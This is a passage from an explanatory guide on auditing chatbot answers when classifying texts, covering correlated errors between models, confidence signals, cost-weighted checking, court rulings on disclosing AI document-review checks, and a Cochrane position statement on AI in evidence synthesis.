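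How much a second model helps depends on how often both models are wrong on the same texts. In an invented example, two models are each wrong on 10% of texts. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of texts and they disagree on 18%. A person who checks the disagreements will catch 90% of the first model's errors. If both are wrong on 7% of texts, they disagree on only 6%, and the same check catches 30% of the first model's errors. The models now agree on 94% of texts rather than 82%, but an answer they agree on is about six times as likely to be wrong.

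Models share many of their errors. They learn from much the same public text, and some are built from others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two Llama models, one apparently based on the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, the figure was 99.87%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so replacing both models with better ones may leave fewer errors but make the remaining ones harder to find by comparing answers.

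Different chatbots' errors are also correlated on forecasting questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the three models are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging would reduce it by more than half.

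Evidence about a chatbot's stated confidence is harder to use, because researchers often don't measure how well that confidence helps find errors. Godhwani and Benrimoh, for example, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy. A chatbot that claims 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time has no gap, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to check. Even GPT-5's gap was very large when its answers were judged against the final list of included studies, so an office should not treat a stated 95% as a 5% chance of error.

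Token probabilities are probably a better guide where developers can still get them. In Rane's tests, most of the flipped answers were on questions where the model gave its top two candidates nearly equal probabilities. The probabilities can therefore identify unstable answers, but a model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

An office that has labelled an audit sample can test any of these signals. For example, it can rank the sampled texts by confidence and count how many of the errors are in the lowest tenth. If that tenth contains half of the errors, the signal is worth using, but if it contains only a tenth of them, the signal is no better than choosing texts at random. Whatever the result, the office should still check some random texts that raised no warning, because otherwise nobody will find the errors that the chatbot makes consistently and confidently.

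### Matching the checking to the cost of an error

Reading one more text is worthwhile when the chance that its answer is wrong, multiplied by the harm that error would do, outweighs the effort of reading it. In the 1,000-text example, 95 of the 143 "yes" answers were wrong, so a reader checking them finds one false alarm per 1.5 texts on average. Only two of the 857 "no" answers were wrong, so finding one miss takes about 430 texts on average. At five minutes per text, finding a false alarm takes less than eight minutes and finding a miss takes about 36 hours.

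If a "yes" cancels a grant, somebody should read every flagged text before the office acts. Reading every "no" is worthwhile only if missing a case would be worse than spending 36 hours reading. That may be true for a drug safety report, but it probably isn't for a library looking for books to shelve under another heading. For cases in between, a few hundred "no" answers make a reasonable sample, and the office can read more if it finds misses. People can check all of a short list, such as Mason City's 19 flagged titles, instead of sampling it.

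A random audit also protects people unequally. It can show a hospital that its system misses few eligible patients overall, but that doesn't help a patient whom the system wrongly rejected. When each error affects an identifiable person, an acceptable average error rate may not be enough, and that person needs some way to have the decision reviewed.

The court in the Mallinckrodt case weighed costs similarly. It judged the sample proportionate because the lawsuits concerned the price of a critical drug for infants and the damages could be huge. The company objected that sampling would be expensive but offered no evidence of this.

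American courts have since disagreed about whether the other side may see the results of such checks. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn used a generative AI tool to decide which documents were relevant, and the plaintiffs asked for its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the answers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on June 30, 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that she applied the same standards as for older review software, and that LinkedIn had already disclosed what the parties' agreement required. The court would order more disclosure only if the plaintiffs showed a "specific deficiency", according to the New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026).

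This rule puts the plaintiffs in an awkward position, since an elusion estimate is one of the main ways to discover a deficiency. The rule doesn't excuse a company from running the test, though the company may not have to share the result. Two days later, another order in the same district required a party to hand over a sample (Paul Hastings, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*). In a 2025 case about Uber, a court let the company check samples of the plaintiffs' decisions about which social media posts were relevant (JD Supra, *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*).

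Parties can also agree on the checks beforehand. Kelly Twigger, a lawyer who hosts a podcast on such cases, describes an agreement in *James v. Cerebro Systems* that sets validation rules specifically for generative AI and requires a party to disclose its prompts. She says it is the first such agreement she has seen and that she would never have agreed to it.

In November 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that promote systematic reviews published a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). The statement calls for human oversight and for full reporting of any AI that makes or suggests judgements. Reviewers remain responsible for the result and, according to the summary in NYMC's *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*, must demonstrate that the AI will not compromise their work. For a team that uses a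 chatbot to screen abstracts, a convincing demonstration would include how many rejected records people reread without seeing the chatbot's answers, and how many of those belonged in the review.
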